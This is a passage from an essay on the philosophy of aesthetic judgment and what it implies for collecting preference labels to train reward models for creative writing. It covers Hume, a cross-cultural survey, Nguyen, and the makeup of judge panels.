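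Windsor accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that Hume's examples of excellence are almost all Western classics, which is weak evidence for a universal standard. Windsor suggests replacing the single standard with several "worlds" of taste, each with its own works and good judges. A romance could then be excellent by the standards of experienced romance readers, even if a poetry critic disliked it. A developer would still have to decide which world each request belongs to.

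### What people say about correctness

In a study of 2,392 people in 19 countries, few treated judgments of beauty as correct or incorrect for everyone, although philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people side with Kant in doing so. For *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (2019), Cova, Olivola and colleagues asked each participant to describe something they found very beautiful, then imagine meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said one of the two must be correct and the other not, while 41% said both were correct and 52% said neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here.

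The answer that only one person could be correct was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% among 200 people in India and Indonesia. People in East Asia most often said that both were correct, while those in South America mostly said that neither was. More educated participants were less likely to think that only one person could be correct. Cova and colleagues used education as a stand-in for experience of art, which they had not measured.

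The wording of the question explains some of the result. The imagined stranger "does not find" the thing beautiful, which could be a true report of the stranger's feelings. In follow-up experiments in the US, 13% thought only one person could be correct when the disagreement was about finding a painting beautiful, and 23% thought so when it was about whether the painting "is beautiful". Even when the disagreement was about whether a tower was round, only 70% thought just one person could be correct. If the question undercounted people who believe beauty has correct answers at the same rate, their true share would be about 33% (23.3 / 70.2), which is still a minority.

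The survey had no question about Hume's clearest cases, such as whether someone who rates a terrible poet as highly as a great one is mistaken. People also argue about films and speak of bad taste, which is odd if they think nobody can be wrong. Cova and colleagues suggest that people may argue to change how others see a work, and that "bad taste" may refer to what a preference reveals about someone's character.

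People's beliefs about taste can't settle whether creative quality has a correct answer, but they affect what people's labels mean. A reader who thinks the idea of correctness doesn't apply to taste may take "Which story is better?" to mean which one they like more. Developers who want a judgment of craft would need to ask about craft more specifically.

### Forming one's own judgment

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen explains why it seems wrong to simply accept experts' verdicts on art, even if aesthetic judgments can be correct and experts judge best. Appreciating art is like playing a game, in which people try to win although the point is to play. Readers try to judge a poem correctly, but the value lies mostly in interpreting and exploring it, so a reader who just accepts an expert's verdict misses most of that value.

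Nguyen gives the example of Brandon, who goes through every museum with an audio guide. He looks where it tells him to, sees the qualities it describes and agrees with its judgments, but never explores a painting on his own. His opinions may all be correct and he has seen every painting for himself, yet he is missing something important. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen adds that people could form aesthetic judgments from testimony, but a social practice against doing so protects an activity they value.

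This argument is a reason to collect labels from readers who have formed their own opinions before seeing vote counts or a critic's verdict, though a developer can't use it to decide which story should win a comparison. On this view, a single choice may also leave out part of a story's value. For example, readers may enjoy one story immediately but have nothing to think about afterward, while they go back to the beginning of another to work out what happened. A developer could detect this difference by asking readers whether they returned to a story, changed their minds about it or wanted to discuss it.

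### What to collect on each view

These positions support four kinds of training data. Each depends on assumptions that an experiment could undermine.

| Data to collect | Main support | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of qualified critics | Hume and Levinson | Critics with equal experience but different schooling still favor different works after careful rereading |
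| Choices by a representative sample of readers | The sociological challenge to critics' authority | Readers reject many of their own choices after reading the texts again |
| Each reader's own choices | Relativism | Readers don't repeat their choices, or their past choices don't help predict their future ones |
| A record of lasting esteem | The test of time | Readers who know neither work prefer forgotten works as often as famous ones from the same period |

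Bourdieu and Smith give a reason to distrust one group's claim to speak for everyone, but they don't recommend polling a representative sample. Their reason alone doesn't show that every reader's choice should count equally.

The evidence for modeling each person's taste from their own choices is stronger for images than for writing. People's ratings of abstract art stayed fairly consistent over a week, and PAMELA could partly predict choices between images when people disagreed. For short passages of writing, models fitted to individual readers did no better than a shared model.

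Lasting esteem has the most direct evidence against it, at least for paintings. In Cutting's class, a few brief viewings of the rarer paintings removed the usual preference for the famous ones. Lasting esteem also can't supply labels for new stories, but a developer could use it to check whether a reward model ranks admired old stories above forgotten ones from the same magazines. The developer would have to avoid works that are too famous, since a language model may recognize a classic from its training data.

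### Whether representative judges are enough

A developer might try to avoid the philosophical dispute by measuring readers' preferences. Whether 60% of adults who read English would prefer one story to another is a question of fact, even if there is no fact about which is better. A random sample can estimate the answer, and a reward model can learn to predict it. The consensual assessment technique also needs no answer key, but it relies on suitable judges rather than a representative sample.

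A sample can be representative only of a particular population, however, and the choice of population can reverse the result. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, general readers judging quality chose the prompted AI excerpts 57% of the time and MFA-trained readers chose them 27% of the time. If a share w of the panel has MFA training, the panel's overall rate is

57% − 30% · w

A panel would prefer the AI excerpts less than half the time if more than about 23% of its readers were MFA-trained. A panel that matched the general population would favor the AI excerpts because it would have almost no MFA-trained readers, while one with equal numbers of MFA-trained and other readers would favor the human excerpts. Random sampling can't determine which panel is right.

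The same problem arises among general readers. Suppose 80 people read one novel a year and 20 people read 20 novels each. The 20 heavy readers do 83% of the reading (400 of 480 novels). A developer could give each person an equal vote or weight the votes by how much people read. The developer could also rely on the judgments of a particular product's users, a genre's fans, or the readers a story was written for. For a bedtime story, children's judgments matter most, but children rarely take part in online studies.

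A representative panel can also share a mistake. A larger panel of labelers who checked summaries by looking for copied sentences would have made the same error, and labeling a text as AI-written lowers its ratings even for qualities, such as coherence, that don't depend on who wrote it. A developer needs some standard besides the panel's votes to call these results mistakes. Parts of a story can be judged by such a standard, because whether the story follows the prompt or a dead character reappears without explanation usually has a correct answer, even if overall quality doesn't.

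Developers who favor representative panels already exclude some readers, such as those who fail attention checks, because a choice should reflect the text, and it can't if the person hasn't read it. The same reasoning applies to someone who reads a Middle English poem without understanding the words, and perhaps to someone who misses an allusion on which the ending depends. Each exclusion makes the panel less representative and more like Hume's true judges. Where developers should stop depends on whether the model is meant to please readers as they are or as they would be after reading more carefully.

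A representative sample of judges can show what a specified group of readers prefers under specified conditions. That is all a developer needs to make a product those readers enjoy. To claim that a model writes better, the developer also has to justify the choice of readers and conditions, and a larger sample can't justify that choice.
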